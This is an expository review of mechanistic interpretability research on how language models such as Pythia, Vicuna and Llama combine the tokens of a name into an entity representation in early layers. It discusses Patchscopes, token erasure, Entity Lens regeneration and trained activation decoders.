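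One neuron, number 6045 in layer 5, did have a recognisable role. It was more active for a randomly chosen baseball player than for a randomly chosen other athlete 89 per cent of the time, and replacing its output with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. It partly amplifies a baseball signal already present, but after the team removed the directions that carry this signal, it was still more active for the baseball player 83 per cent of the time. Outside the athlete prompts, it also fired on unrelated text, such as "External" in "External Links".

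### The multi-token embedding

Nanda and colleagues used these experiments to propose the multi-token embedding hypothesis, which says that early layers build an embedding of a name at its last token, usually within the first 10 to 20 per cent of the layers, and that later layers can read attributes such as sport or team from it by linear projection. They call it an embedding because it depends mainly on the name and very little on the text before it. The fifth post tests how far that is true of early layers in general. The hypothesis is close to subject enrichment, but adds that each attribute has its own linear direction.

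It also answers the question that patching a shared token like "Ross" leaves open. Pythia goes from representing the two names separately to representing their combination mostly between layers 2 and 6. The evidence is strong for sport but weaker for identity, because a readout with three possible answers cannot distinguish Michael Jordan from Tim Duncan. Nanda and colleagues say that they are extrapolating from athletes to other entities. When famous people share a name, they guess that the model either represents only the more famous one or builds a combined vector that context later disambiguates.

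Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave up trying to explain how the MLPs perform the lookup after six or seven person-months. Their best guess is that there is little more interpretable structure to find. They argue that an image classifier can use intermediate features such as edges because edges help with images it has never seen. Memorised facts don't generalise in this way, since knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball is almost no help in working out George Brett's sport. The useful features are therefore either specific to one athlete or the answer itself, and a neuron in between may be an arbitrary mixture that responds, for example, with a strength of 3 to LeBron James and 1 to Aaron Judge. Each neuron is then a small lookup table, and the model adds the tables up. They recommend treating the early MLPs as a black box, much as researchers treat the embedding table.

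The argument applies fully only to pure memorisation, but this task has some shortcuts, since the name tokens alone gave the right sport about half the time. The failed search is limited evidence, because 1,500 facts are few for five layers with about 50,000 neurons in total. The argument also doesn't rule out a neuron for "is Michael Jordan", which would be specific to one athlete but still easy to interpret.

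### Later evidence for and against

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) report such neurons, which they call entity cells. For each of 200 popular entities, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and ranked all MLP neurons by how strongly and consistently each responded at the last token of the name. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the top-ranked neuron was in the first six layers for 99 per cent of the entities.

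They then multiplied the activation of the Obama neuron by −3, which reduced a normalised score for recall about Obama from 1 to 0.12 and left the score for Trump at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test. In the reverse experiment, they replaced the name in a question with "X", gave "X" the average vector of many entities and activated the named entity's neuron. The right answer was then among the model's five most likely next tokens for 63 per cent of the questions it could answer with the name present. When they activated another entity's neuron instead, the right answer was in the top five for under 2 per cent.

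This is the most serious challenge to the view that the lookup has no readable parts, and it conflicts with the finding that Michael Jordan's facts depend on different neurons. However, the interventions were strong. Multiplying by −3 reverses a neuron's output instead of just removing it, and Yona and colleagues used whichever activation strength between 1 and 200 worked best for each entity. A neuron that can steer the model under such strong interventions may contribute much less at its normal activation.

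It is also unclear whether the neurons represent identities. One neuron ranked first for most misspellings of "Barack Obama", and another for variants of "FBI", which suggests that these neurons do more than match particular tokens. But Yona and colleagues' list assigns one neuron to both "Japan" and "Empire of Japan", and another to both "Madrid" and "Atlético de Madrid". Atlético de Madrid is a football club, so the neuron it shares with the city seems to respond to the last word rather than the whole name. Many of the other entities, such as Paris and Peru, have one-word names that may need no combining. The causal effects were weaker and less consistent in the other model families Yona and colleagues tried, which did not include Pythia.

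*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives a more general reason to keep studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders, which many researchers had adopted because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret.

Other results support a lookup spread over several layers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested 2,000 facts of many kinds for each of two models. They froze the name's hidden states after a given layer, so that later layers received them unchanged, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still gave the right answer. On average this was about layer 5 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. They then fed the name through as few layers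 as possible and gave the skipped layers states from a different name. Most facts needed several layers, though a third of the sets of layers in Llama and over three quarters in Qwen skipped at least one. In about 80 per cent of cases they also found a second, deeper set that was enough for the right answer, but they do not know whether the models use it without intervention.

Two results from Hochman and colleagues complicate the idea of a single finished vector. When only the layers after the stopping point received the finished state and the earlier ones received another name's states, Llama lost the answer in 44.5 per cent of cases and Qwen in 56 per cent. Later tokens may read the name before its representation is complete, though information from the other name could also have interfered. When they used Patchscopes on multi-token names, they could decode the full name somewhere along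 the path in only 13 per cent of cases in Llama and 9 per cent in Qwen. Evidently, a fact about a person can be available at their name before Patchscopes can identify the name.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) repeated the probing experiment on a version of the athlete dataset in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and treated the layers where probe accuracy rose fastest as the lookup. They then retrained only the MLPs in those layers to assign some athletes a different sport. These edits held up better than edits to components chosen by causal tracing, both when the questions were made multiple choice and when the researchers tried to retrain the model on the original facts. This comparison is more informative than a single successful edit because it shows that the location of the edit matters.

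Small artificial models can be explained more completely. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes models in which each subject's embedding holds its facts and the MLP only selects the requested one. That arrangement is not enough for "Michael Jordan", because each of the name's tokens also appears in many other people's names, so the model must look up his facts from the combination. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives a recipe for building an MLP that stores facts with optimal capacity and still works inside a one-layer transformer. It is not yet known whether the MLPs of trained language models store facts in a similar way.

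## Reading a name layer by layer with Patchscopes

The readout for athletes could only output a sport. Identifying the person a hidden state represents requires a readout that can output any name. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the language model itself as the readout. Their method, Patchscopes, requires no training. It inserts a hidden state into a second prompt and lets the model continue the text, so the answer can be anything the model can write.

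### How the method works

Suppose the question is what a model has made of "Diana, Princess of Wales" by layer 6. The experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on the name alone (the source prompt) and save the hidden state at its last token, "Wales", after layer 6.
2. Start a second run on a target prompt. It lists Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, each with a colon and a short description such as "American actor", and ends with a bare "x".
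3. After layer 6 of this second run, overwrite the hidden state at "x" with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers run and the model generate text.

The list pairs names with descriptions, so the model continues the pattern by describing whatever replaces "x". The target prompt contains no part of Diana's name, so only the inserted vector can lead the model to describe her in the second run.

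Five choices define a Patchscope: the target prompt $T$, the position $i^*$ that receives the state, a mapping $f$ that may transform the state on the way, the target model $M^*$ and the target layer $\ell^*$. With a bar for the hidden states of the target run, the operation is

$$\bar{x}_{i^*}^{\,\ell^*} \leftarrow f(x_i^{\ell})$$

In Diana's case the target model is the source model, the target layer equals the source layer, and the mapping leaves the state as it is. Other settings reproduce older methods:

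| Method | Target prompt | Mapping | Target layer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity description | Names with descriptions, then "x" | None | Same as source | Generated text |
| Logit lens | Any | None | Last | Next-token probabilities |
| Tuned lens | Any | Learned, one per layer | Last | Next-token probabilities |
| Causal tracing | Source prompt with noise on the name | None | Same as source | Probability of the answer |

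The logit lens inserts the state after the last layer, where only the unembedding remains, so the rest of the target prompt has no effect. Causal tracing runs the remaining layers, as an entity description does, but its target prompt still contains the original question. It can show that a state helps the model answer that question, but not what the state represents.

Patchscopes makes early states readable by running them through the remaining layers. This is also the method's main weakness, because those layers may do the processing that the experimenter hopes to find in the earlier ones. The results also depend on the target prompt. In another experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried to predict the source model's next token using a prompt that only repeats tokens. This was more accurate than the logit lens from layer 10 upwards in four models, but no better in the first ten layers.

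### Diana and Alexander

The Diana example comes from Vicuna 13B, a chat version of Meta's LLaMA with 40 layers. The right-hand column gives Ghandeharioun and colleagues' own reading of each output:

| Layer | Generated description | Entity |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | "Country in the United Kingdom" | Wales |
| 3 | "Country in Europe" | Wales |
| 4 | A title of ruling queens and queens consort | A princess, nobody in particular |
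| 5 | A title of the Prince of Wales's wife | A princess, nobody in particular |
| 6 | Diana, with her dates, her marriage and her charity work | Diana |

From layer to layer, the descriptions incorporate the words of the name from last to first. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, an interactive article on the method, Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) observed the same backward order in other names, but they say the pattern needs study at scale. The architecture does not impose this order, since an attention head at the position of "Wales" can already read "Diana" in layer 1.

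The results for "Alexander the Great" in Pythia 12B, which has 36 layers, are stranger. Layer 1 gives Great Britain, layers 2 and 3 give the crash of 1929 and the Great Depression, layer 4 gives Wall Street, and layer 5 gives an ancient Greek ruler. The text generated at layer 1 was "Britain: Country in the European Union". The target run had received little more than the word "Great", added a likely next word and described the result. The early outputs therefore don't show that the model represents Britain or the Depression before it identifies Alexander.

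Other names also decode to the wrong entity at first. From the layer 1 state of "Will Smith", Vicuna continued with "sonian" and described the Smithsonian museum. "Queen Victoria" first became Victoria's Secret, and in Pythia the last fragment of "Titanic", "c", became "cloud". The target run produced these wrong entities by continuing from an isolated last token. They suggest that the earlier tokens have had little effect so far, but they don't suggest that the source run ever represented Great Britain.

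In all the published examples, the right entity appears within the first 15 per cent of the layers. In Vicuna this happens at layer 2 for James Bond, layer 3 for Will Smith and Dwayne Johnson, and layer 5 for Paris Hilton. In Pythia it happens at layer 2 for Will Smith, layer 3 for "Saturday Night Live" and layer 4 for "Nineteen Eighty-Four". This fits Nanda and colleagues' estimate of 10 to 20 per cent. However, the examples are a few famous names that the researchers chose as illustrations.

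### Measuring 400 names

Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran a broader test on the 200 most popular and the 200 least popular entities from PopQA, a set of questions about entities. They decoded the last token of each name after each of the first ten layers, using the same three example descriptions, and compared each output with a short Wikipedia description of the entity.

Their main score, RougeL, rests on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If $s$ is the length of this sequence, $g$ the length of the generated text and $r$ that of the reference, a common form of the score is

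$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad P = \frac{s}{g}, \qquad R = \frac{s}{r}$$

Suppose the reference for Will Smith is "American actor" and the model writes "American actor and rapper". Then $s$ is 2, $P$ is 0.5, $R$ is 1 and the score is 0.67. The output "American actor" would score 1, even if the state represented Leonardo DiCaprio. A rising score therefore shows that the descriptions increasingly fit the right kind of entity, but it is weaker evidence that they fit the right individual. Two other measures, one of shared words in any order and one of similarity in meaning, showed similar trends but have the same limitation.

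In Vicuna 7B and 13B, the scores rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell. Rare entities scored much lower than popular ones, but the scores can't show why. The model may fail to combine the tokens of a rare name, or it may combine them but know little about the entity. It may also know the entity but describe it in words that differ from Wikipedia's.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that the fall after layer 5 comes from a leak from the placeholder "x" rather than a loss of information about the name. If the saved state is inserted after layer 8, the first eight layers have already computed their own states for "x", and these remain in place. The first generated token comes directly from the patched position. Every later token passes through all the layers, and in the first eight it attends to the leftover states of "x" instead of the inserted name.

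The examples support this explanation. Vicuna described Paris Hilton as a socialite at layers 5 and 6, but at layer 7 it wrote "Placeholder for a variable or concept". At layer 10, it described James Bond as a variable for the number of a film in the James Bond series. This answer mixes the name with the placeholder, so the name was evidently still present in the inserted state. Ghandeharioun and colleagues did not measure how much of the fall this leak explains.

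Inserting the state at the first layer leaves almost nothing of the placeholder to leak. Hussein and colleagues did this in a 40-layer model and had another language model rate each description against Wikipedia. They concluded that names are typically resolved before layer 20. This limit is much looser than layer 5, and "early" would then cover the first half of the model. Inserting at the first layer also has a drawback, because a state from layer 15 then enters a layer that normally receives embeddings. For Patchscopes in general, Hussein and colleagues suggest starting with equal source and target layers, and inserting earlier when the output should be open-ended text.

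Unexpectedly, the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia produced better descriptions than the 12-billion-parameter version. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that the larger model may favour producing output over processing its input. The smaller model may also have followed the list format better, in which case the scores are weak evidence of how either model resolves names.

The researchers also used Vicuna 13B to decode hidden states from Vicuna 7B. The larger model's hidden states have more entries, so the researchers used pairs of states to learn the mapping $f$ from one model to the other. The descriptions generally improved for both popular and rare entities. This may be because the stronger model is better at putting a state into words, but it also contains more facts about obscure people and places and could add some that the 7B model never had.

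### What the target run adds

Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the patch can add information, so a good description does not prove that the inserted state contained everything in the description. The method does guarantee that the inserted state is the only information that comes from the source prompt.

When the source and target layers are both 6, the MLPs from layer 7 onwards can process the inserted state much as they would have in the source run, but the state can no longer attend to "Diana". "Resolved at layer 6" therefore means that layer 6 is the first layer by which attention has brought enough of the name to the last token for the later layers to identify the right person. The parts of the name may not yet have been combined into one representation at that layer.

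The athlete experiments suggest that attention gathers the parts of a name in the first two layers and the MLPs combine them mostly in the next five. A Patchscope could therefore make such a name look resolved at the second layer, where "Will Smith" first appears in Pythia 12B, before the MLPs have done most of the combining.

Even with this limit, a Patchscope shows more than a probe does. The model itself decodes the state, so a correct description proves that the model's later layers can use it. Patching and knockout experiments are needed to test whether those layers use it in the same way when the model answers a question about Diana.

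### Whose knowledge the description contains

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also used Patchscopes to extract single facts about an entity, with target prompts such as "The largest city in x". In GPT-J (28 layers), Patchscopes did significantly better than probes on six of 12 kinds of fact. For the chief executives of companies, Patchscopes averaged 48 per cent accuracy and the probe 5 per cent. The comparison favoured Patchscopes because half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples for training and testing a probe, and because a Patchscope was counted as correct if the answer appeared at any target layer.

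Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether such results need the hidden state. They call information privileged if it can be read only from inside the inspected model, not from its input. Across six of the same kinds of fact, Patchscopes averaged 38 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 27 per cent in Ministral-8B-Instruct. Given only the source text and the question, without the hidden state, the same models scored 64 and 68 per cent. Success on these questions therefore doesn't show that a decoder has found anything beyond the words of the input.

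Those words may be recoverable from a hidden state. Li and colleagues trained a small model to reconstruct the source text from one hidden state at layer 15 of Llama (32 layers), then asked Llama the question with this imperfect text. The answers were right for 44 per cent of countries' currencies, compared with 31 per cent for Patchscopes. For athletes' sports, Patchscopes did better, with 73 per cent right compared with 49. A target run could therefore describe Diana because it recovers the words of her name and resolves them itself.

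To separate the knowledge of the two models, Li and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on biographies of invented people and used a copy without this training as the decoder. When the countries, foods and games in the biographies were also invented, Patchscopes failed on every question. This was a severe test because the decoder would have had to write answers it had never seen. With real attributes shuffled among the people, Patchscopes scored 10 per cent or less on four of the six attributes, but 24 per cent on favourite sport and 27 per cent on favourite board game. Li and colleagues attribute these two higher scores to chance, because there are few likely answers and Patchscopes gets one attempt per target layer.

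They then gave the decoder the knowledge instead. In a larger set of invented people, the accuracy of Patchscopes depended little on whether the inspected model knew them:

| Attribute | Both models trained on the people | Only the decoder trained |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 18% | 24% |
| Food | 35% | 38% |
| Drink | 33% | 34% |
| Music | 47% | 42% |
| Sport | 34% | 35% |
| Board game | 43% | 50% |

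Many of these hits may be guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. If the scores are just as high when the inspected model contains no information about a person, they are not evidence of what information it contains.

This objection does less to weaken the claim that the model combines a name's tokens in early layers, because that claim concerns which person the state refers to, not what the model knows about the person. Dwayne Johnson is a better example than Diana, whom a decoder might well guess from "Princess of Wales" alone. At layers 1 and 2, Vicuna described the company Johnson & Johnson, and at layer 3 it described an actor and wrestler known as "The Rock". The target prompt contains nothing that identifies this Johnson, so by layer 3 the state at "Johnson" must have carried some information from "Dwayne".

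### Missed names and lucky hits

A failed decoding is hard to interpret because the fault may lie in the target prompt rather than the state. Hochman and colleagues, for example, had low success rates with Patchscopes. They used the original list prompt and tried every target layer, so a poor choice of target layer does not explain the failures. But they counted an output as a success only if it contained the full name, so "American actor and rapper" would be a failure for Will Smith. They also took states only from the layers on the computation path they had identified for each fact. The failures therefore don't show that the names were unresolved.

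Patchscopes can fail on small models. *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) tested three models of 0.5 to about 4 billion parameters on descriptions of 200 everyday objects. A similarity measure and activation patching both showed that the hidden states contained information about the object's name, but a Patchscopes-style readout stayed near chance. Patching had a clear effect only when the states for the whole description were patched in together. The effect was weak with a single state from halfway through the model, which is closer to what a Patchscope receives. The readout may therefore have missed the name partly because a single vector contained little information about it.

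The opposite error also occurs. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), a study of multi-step questions, warns that Patchscopes can produce random text from the earliest layers. This text often mentions common entities, such as countries and cities, that may match the expected answer by chance. Most filters meant to remove such text barely changed the study's results, which shifted clearly only after the 90 per cent of outputs least similar to the question were removed. A chance match becomes more likely as an experimenter tries more layers, especially if one match counts as success.

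### Decoders that learn to read hidden states

A decoder that hasn't been trained to read hidden states has to process an unfamiliar vector as if it were an ordinary word. Several groups have since trained decoders to read these vectors. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples. The training tasks included answering questions about a model's instructions, making yes-or-no classifications, and predicting the text before or after the tokens whose states the decoder received.

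They also addressed the challenge of the invented people. They trained the inspected models on biographies of and interviews with 100 fictional people, whose attributes they had shuffled, but kept these facts from the decoders. The source prompt was "My name is" followed by a person's name, and the decoder had to answer questions such as what the person's favourite food was. In the open models, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent with an untrained decoder to about 14 per cent with a trained one. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. The trained decoders also beat Patchscopes in all four models.

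Since the decoders had never seen these facts and the prompts did not contain them, accuracy beyond guessing must come from the hidden states. Descriptions can therefore carry privileged information about a named person, though these decoders recovered only a small part of it. Karvonen and colleagues note that the decoders often answer wrongly and give no sign of doubt. The inspected models' own success also depended on how the question was asked. They answered over 80 per cent of open questions about the people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

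Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* that training a decoder also helps, particularly when the decoder is a copy of the model it describes. They trained models to describe what activates particular directions in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B. A trained copy of Llama scored 76 out of 100 on new directions, while a trained Qwen3-8B scored 70. SelfIE, an untrained method very similar to Patchscopes, scored 40, even when the researchers chose the best of five strengths for the inserted vector. The difference was much smaller for complete hidden states, which Patchscopes decodes. On a separate measure, the trained copy scored 50 and SelfIE scored 43. These tests did not involve names, but they suggest that an untrained decoder can fail to describe a vector that a trained one describes correctly.

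*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, adds a check on the description. One model describes a hidden state in words, and a second tries to rebuild the state from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, and the rebuilt states captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals. This check does not show whether a name has been resolved, because the second model starts as a copy of the inspected model's lower layers. Given a description that merely repeated the words "Diana, Princess of Wales", it could compute much of the state itself.

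The descriptions also tend to capture the theme but get details wrong. For a text about a historical dynasty, they might name a king the text doesn't mention. This is a serious fault when studying names, because the task is to identify a specific person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens, but a name that is complete only at its last token has few neighbours to compare. They also trained their decoders on middle-to-late layers, and Karvonen and colleagues ran their tests halfway through the model. Neither group tested the first 15 per cent of the layers, where the change from Wales to Diana appears with Patchscopes.

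## What the last token keeps of the name: erasure, reconstruction and identity

A model can describe Diana correctly from the hidden state at "Wales", the last token of her name, even if that state no longer contains the word "Diana". Whether the state identifies the person is therefore a separate question from whether it keeps the words of the name. Two results about the words seem to contradict each other. Linear probes soon fail to find a name's tokens at its last position, yet a model can often write out the whole name from the hidden state there.

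### Tokens that probes can no longer read

Feucht and colleagues expected the hidden state at "Wars" in "Star Wars" to contain some trace of "Star". They had trained their probes for nearby tokens on 428,000 tokens of mixed text, and they tested them on names from CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' collection of factual prompts. They kept the prompts that each model completed correctly, 5,063 for Llama-2-7b and 5,495 for Llama-3-8b. Both models have 32 layers.

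Contrary to what Feucht and colleagues expected, accuracy fell steeply in the early layers at the last token of a name, both for the preceding tokens and for the last token itself. They place the loss at around layer 10 in Llama-2-7b. The decline was much gentler at other tokens. They call the effect token erasure, and they also found it at the last tokens of named entities and of about 80,000 multi-token words in Wikipedia, so it does not come from the short factual prompts.

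A shortage of names in the probes' training data does not seem to explain their failures, because they should then have failed equally at the first and middle tokens of names, and they did not. Token sequences in names were also about as rare in the training text as those elsewhere. When a name had only one token, the probes could still decode the token before it almost every time, so erasure seems to need several tokens that belong together.

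Tokens also become harder to decode partway through newer models processing ordinary text. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained probes to identify the current token in models including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The token was easy to decode in the earliest layers, hardest around the middle, and partly decodable again later. These models process text from left to right, so a token's identity cannot come from earlier positions unless the token is a repeat. The later recovery therefore implies that the middle layers still contained the identity in some form.

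Rizwan and colleagues' results also count against the simplest explanation of erasure, which is that the model replaces the tokens with their meaning. Around the same depth, the hidden states became less useful for several tasks that depend on meaning, such as retrieval. These tasks used whole sentences, so names may behave differently. Still, a drop in a probe's accuracy does not show that the model has built anything to replace the tokens.

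### Using erasure to find a model's vocabulary

Feucht and colleagues regard erasure as the footprint of an implicit vocabulary, a set of token sequences that the model treats as single units. To find these units, they gave every sequence in a text an erasure score. For a sequence of $n$ tokens, it can be written as

$$\text{erasure score} = \frac{D_{\text{last}} + D_{\text{inside}} - D_{\text{before}}}{2n+1}$$

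Each $D$ adds up drops, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that a probe gives to the correct token. $D_{\text{last}}$ is the drop for the sequence's last token, read from its own hidden state. For the other two terms, probes at every position in the sequence try to recover the tokens one and two places back. Drops for tokens inside the sequence go into $D_{\text{inside}}$, and drops for tokens before its start go into $D_{\text{before}}$. Dividing by $2n+1$, the total number of drops, makes sequences of different lengths comparable. "Calgary", which Llama-2-7b reads as "Cal", "g" and "ary", has seven terms:

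| Probe at | Token to recover | Effect of a drop on the score |
|---|---|---|
| "ary" | "ary" | Raises it |
| "ary" | "g" | Raises it |
| "ary" | "Cal" | Raises it |
| "g" | "Cal" | Raises it |
| "g" | One before "Cal" | Lowers it |
| "Cal" | One before "Cal" | Lowers it |
| "Cal" | Two before "Cal" | Lowers it |

The negative terms stop the method from choosing part of a unit. If it considered only "g" and "ary", the loss of "Cal" would lower their score. To divide a whole document, the method takes the highest-scoring sequence first, then keeps adding the next highest-scoring one that doesn't overlap with those already chosen.

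The score measures erasure, but it also rises when preceding tokens become easier to read between the two layers. If the four probabilities that count in favour of "Calgary" all fell from 1 to 0 and nothing else changed, the score would be 4/7, or 0.57. The top sequence in one test, "lower case", also has three tokens but scored 0.74. By the formula, the excess can only come from preceding tokens that became easier to read.

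The method works poorly as a way to list a model's vocabulary. It recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b from 500 Wikipedia articles. Of these sequences, 31 per cent were multi-token words and 14 per cent were named entities. The method found only 1.6 per cent of the words and entities in the articles, partly because the list leaves out sequences that appear only once. Ending the comparison at layer 5 or layer 13 instead of layer 9 reduced that share to 0.2 or 0.3 per cent. For Llama-3-8b, only 5 per cent of about 900 sequences were words or entities.

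Feucht and colleagues point out that no reference list of a model's units exists, and that some of the other sequences could plausibly be units. Llama-3-8b's list includes "gold medalists" and "by per capita income", but also "order of the NK", which is harder to defend. Erasure is clear on average, but it is weak evidence that a model treats any particular sequence as a unit.

### Writing the whole name from one vector

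Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, asked whether a model can regenerate a name from the hidden state at its last token. They inserted this state in place of an input embedding and added a second vector, the task vector, trained to make the model write the name. They used one task vector per layer for all names and left the model unchanged. A single vector cannot store thousands of names, so the spelling must come from the inserted state or from information already in the model.

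They tested models from the Pythia and Phi families on names in news text. The names had a median length of three tokens, and only exact matches counted. The best three models, each with 32 layers, recovered up to 65 per cent of the names, and states from the middle layers worked best. Given only the embedding of the last token, before any layer had run, Phi-2 recovered 33 per cent. Only about 13 per cent of the names have a single token, so Phi-2 must have guessed many longer names from their last token. The layers therefore account for the rise from 33 to 64 per cent, Phi-2's best result.

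This ability is largely specific to names. As a control, Morand and colleagues trained new task vectors to regenerate random three-token sequences, and Phi-2 got only 9 per cent right. How often a name appeared in the Pile, a large collection of training text, mattered more than how many tokens it had. Middle-layer states were often enough to regenerate a common name, but often not an uncommon one.

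Many failures were close. These come from layer 15 of Phi-2, and the last column is an interpretation:

| Name in the text | Name the model wrote | What the two share |
|---|---|---|
| Rangoon | Yangon | The city |
| M. Waugh | J. Waugh | The surname |
| IGLS | GLIS | The letters |
| Roberto Mancini | Carlo Mazzone | Italian football |

"Yangon" counts as an error, although it is the current name of the same city, so the state seems to have kept the place better than the spelling. With "Carlo Mazzone", the model produced a suitable kind of person but the wrong one, which suggests that the state did not keep the person's identity.

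When Phi-2 could also see the original sentence, it wrote the exact name from the layer 20 state in 93 per cent of cases. It could now copy the name if it identified where the name began. Random sequences reached only 19 per cent, even in this easier test. Morand and colleagues conclude that the last token does not generally store the whole name. It could, since they trained artificial vectors that made the model write almost any name, but storing the whole name is usually unnecessary when the model can look back at the text.

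They also averaged the states of all the tokens in a name. The average was better for regenerating the name but worse for finding a related entity, such as the country a landmark is in.

Morand and colleagues call their method the Entity Lens when they apply it to every token of a text. In "The City of Lights iconic landmark", it decoded the state at "Lights" as "City of Lights" at layer 6 of Phi-2, and the state at "landmark" as "Eiffel Tower" at layer 32. The method did not reveal a layer at which the model finishes resolving a name. When the researchers set one attention or MLP output at a time to zero, only those in the first layer had a clear effect on the representation.

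### Why a probe can fail where a model succeeds

Even when a name is described as "erased" from the last token's state, information about it remains there. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in standard left-to-right transformers, two different prompts almost surely produce different states at the last token. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, random initial weights and ordinary training. In billions of comparisons across six models, they found no two prompts with the same state. They also recovered exact prompts from the states at all positions of a layer, by trying vocabulary tokens at each position until one reproduced the state. Recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, but they have no efficient method for it. The theorem does not show whether the difference between two states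 is large enough for later layers to use.

Erasure does show that a probe can no longer read the tokens. A probe multiplies the state by a single matrix, so it finds "Star" only if roughly the same directions indicate "Star" in every text. A generating model runs the state through all its layers and can draw on its own knowledge. If the state identifies the film series, the model can write "Star Wars" even if the state no longer contains the tokens themselves.

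The two controls fit this explanation. In the early layers, probes can still decode nearby tokens fairly well from ordinary tokens, but Phi-2 can seldom regenerate a random sequence. Probes do badly at the end of a name, where regeneration often works. This comparison is indirect because the probing experiments used Llama models and the regeneration tests used others. Running both methods on the same hidden states would be a better test.

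Evidence also suggests that models fetch spelling and meaning separately. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of attention heads that help a model repeat a word from earlier in its text. Some copy the next token, while others, called concept induction heads, attend to the end of the word and help copy it as a whole. When Llama-2-7b is about to repeat "windowpane", which is split into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", the first kind attends to "window" and the second to "ane".

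Feucht and colleagues then replaced the outputs of each kind of head with their averages. Without the token-copying heads, Llama-2-7b could no longer repeat nonsense, but it could still translate words and give synonyms. With 32 of these heads disabled, it paraphrased a sentence it should have repeated. Disabling the concept heads made the model worse at translation and synonyms but not at exact copying. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

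To test what the concept heads carry, Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 of them from a prompt that translated a Spanish word into Italian, and copied them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then tended to write the first prompt's word in Chinese. These heads evidently carry a word's meaning independently of its original spelling or language, and the output depends on that meaning. If the model can copy the spelling from the individual tokens, keeping it at the last token is less useful, though this does not prove that erasure happens for that reason.

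The spelling may not disappear completely either. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025), Feucht, Wallace and Bau used the weights of the two kinds of head to transform the state at a word's last token. With the concept heads' weights, sums such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing gave the right word in 80 per cent of cases, compared with 47 per cent for the raw states. The token heads' weights worked best for changes of form, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Both transformations are linear, so some information about written form can still be read out linearly. But this test was easier than the probes' task, because the right answer only had to be the closest among the words in that exercise, whereas the probes had to pick from 32,000 tokens.

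When Li and colleagues reconstructed a text from the states at all its positions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly answered 82 per cent of questions about countries' currencies. It did equally well with the original text, but answered only 44 per cent correctly with a text reconstructed from a single state. The words remain available to the model even where a single state preserves them imperfectly.

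### Different mentions of the same entity

Identifying an entity takes more than recovering the spelling of its name, since "Obama" and "Barack Obama" should lead to one person, while "Georgia" can mean a country or an American state. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) tested whether hidden states group mentions by entity. They used about 160,000 sentences and five models: GPT-2, two sizes of Llama-2, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model read every sentence twice, and the researchers took the hidden state at the last token of the second mention, so even a name at the start of a sentence had access to the words that follow it.

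For each entity, Sakata and colleagues formed a cluster around the average of its mentions. Purity measures the share of the cluster that belongs to that entity, and inverse purity measures the share of the entity's mentions that fall inside the cluster. The F1 score combines the two, and is 1 when the entity is perfectly separated from all others. Because random vectors also look well separated in a space with thousands of dimensions, they first reduced the states to 20 dimensions. Llama-2-7B still scored 0.90, only 3 per cent less than with all 4,096 dimensions.

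Each model's score is the area under its curve of F1 against difficulty. At their best layers, the models scored 0.8 to 0.9 when one name could refer to several entities, and 0.66 to 0.8 when one entity had several names. In Llama-2-7B (32 layers), the score for shared names rose from 0.38 at layer 0 to 0.87 at layer 8, and the score for entities with several names rose from 0.3 to 0.81. Separation usually peaked about a fifth of the way through the model and was weaker in later layers. Very different names for the same entity remained difficult. For the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés, Llama-2-7B's F1 was only 0.5.

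The 20 dimensions came from linear discriminant analysis, which uses the entity labels to choose the directions that best separate the groups. The result shows that a small subspace separates the entities, but not that the model relies on it. Static word vectors scored lower after the same analysis, so the labels alone do not explain the scores. Context might explain part of them, because sentences about Georgia the country share a topic. A hidden state that contained only "Georgia" and the topic could fall into the right cluster without identifying the country.

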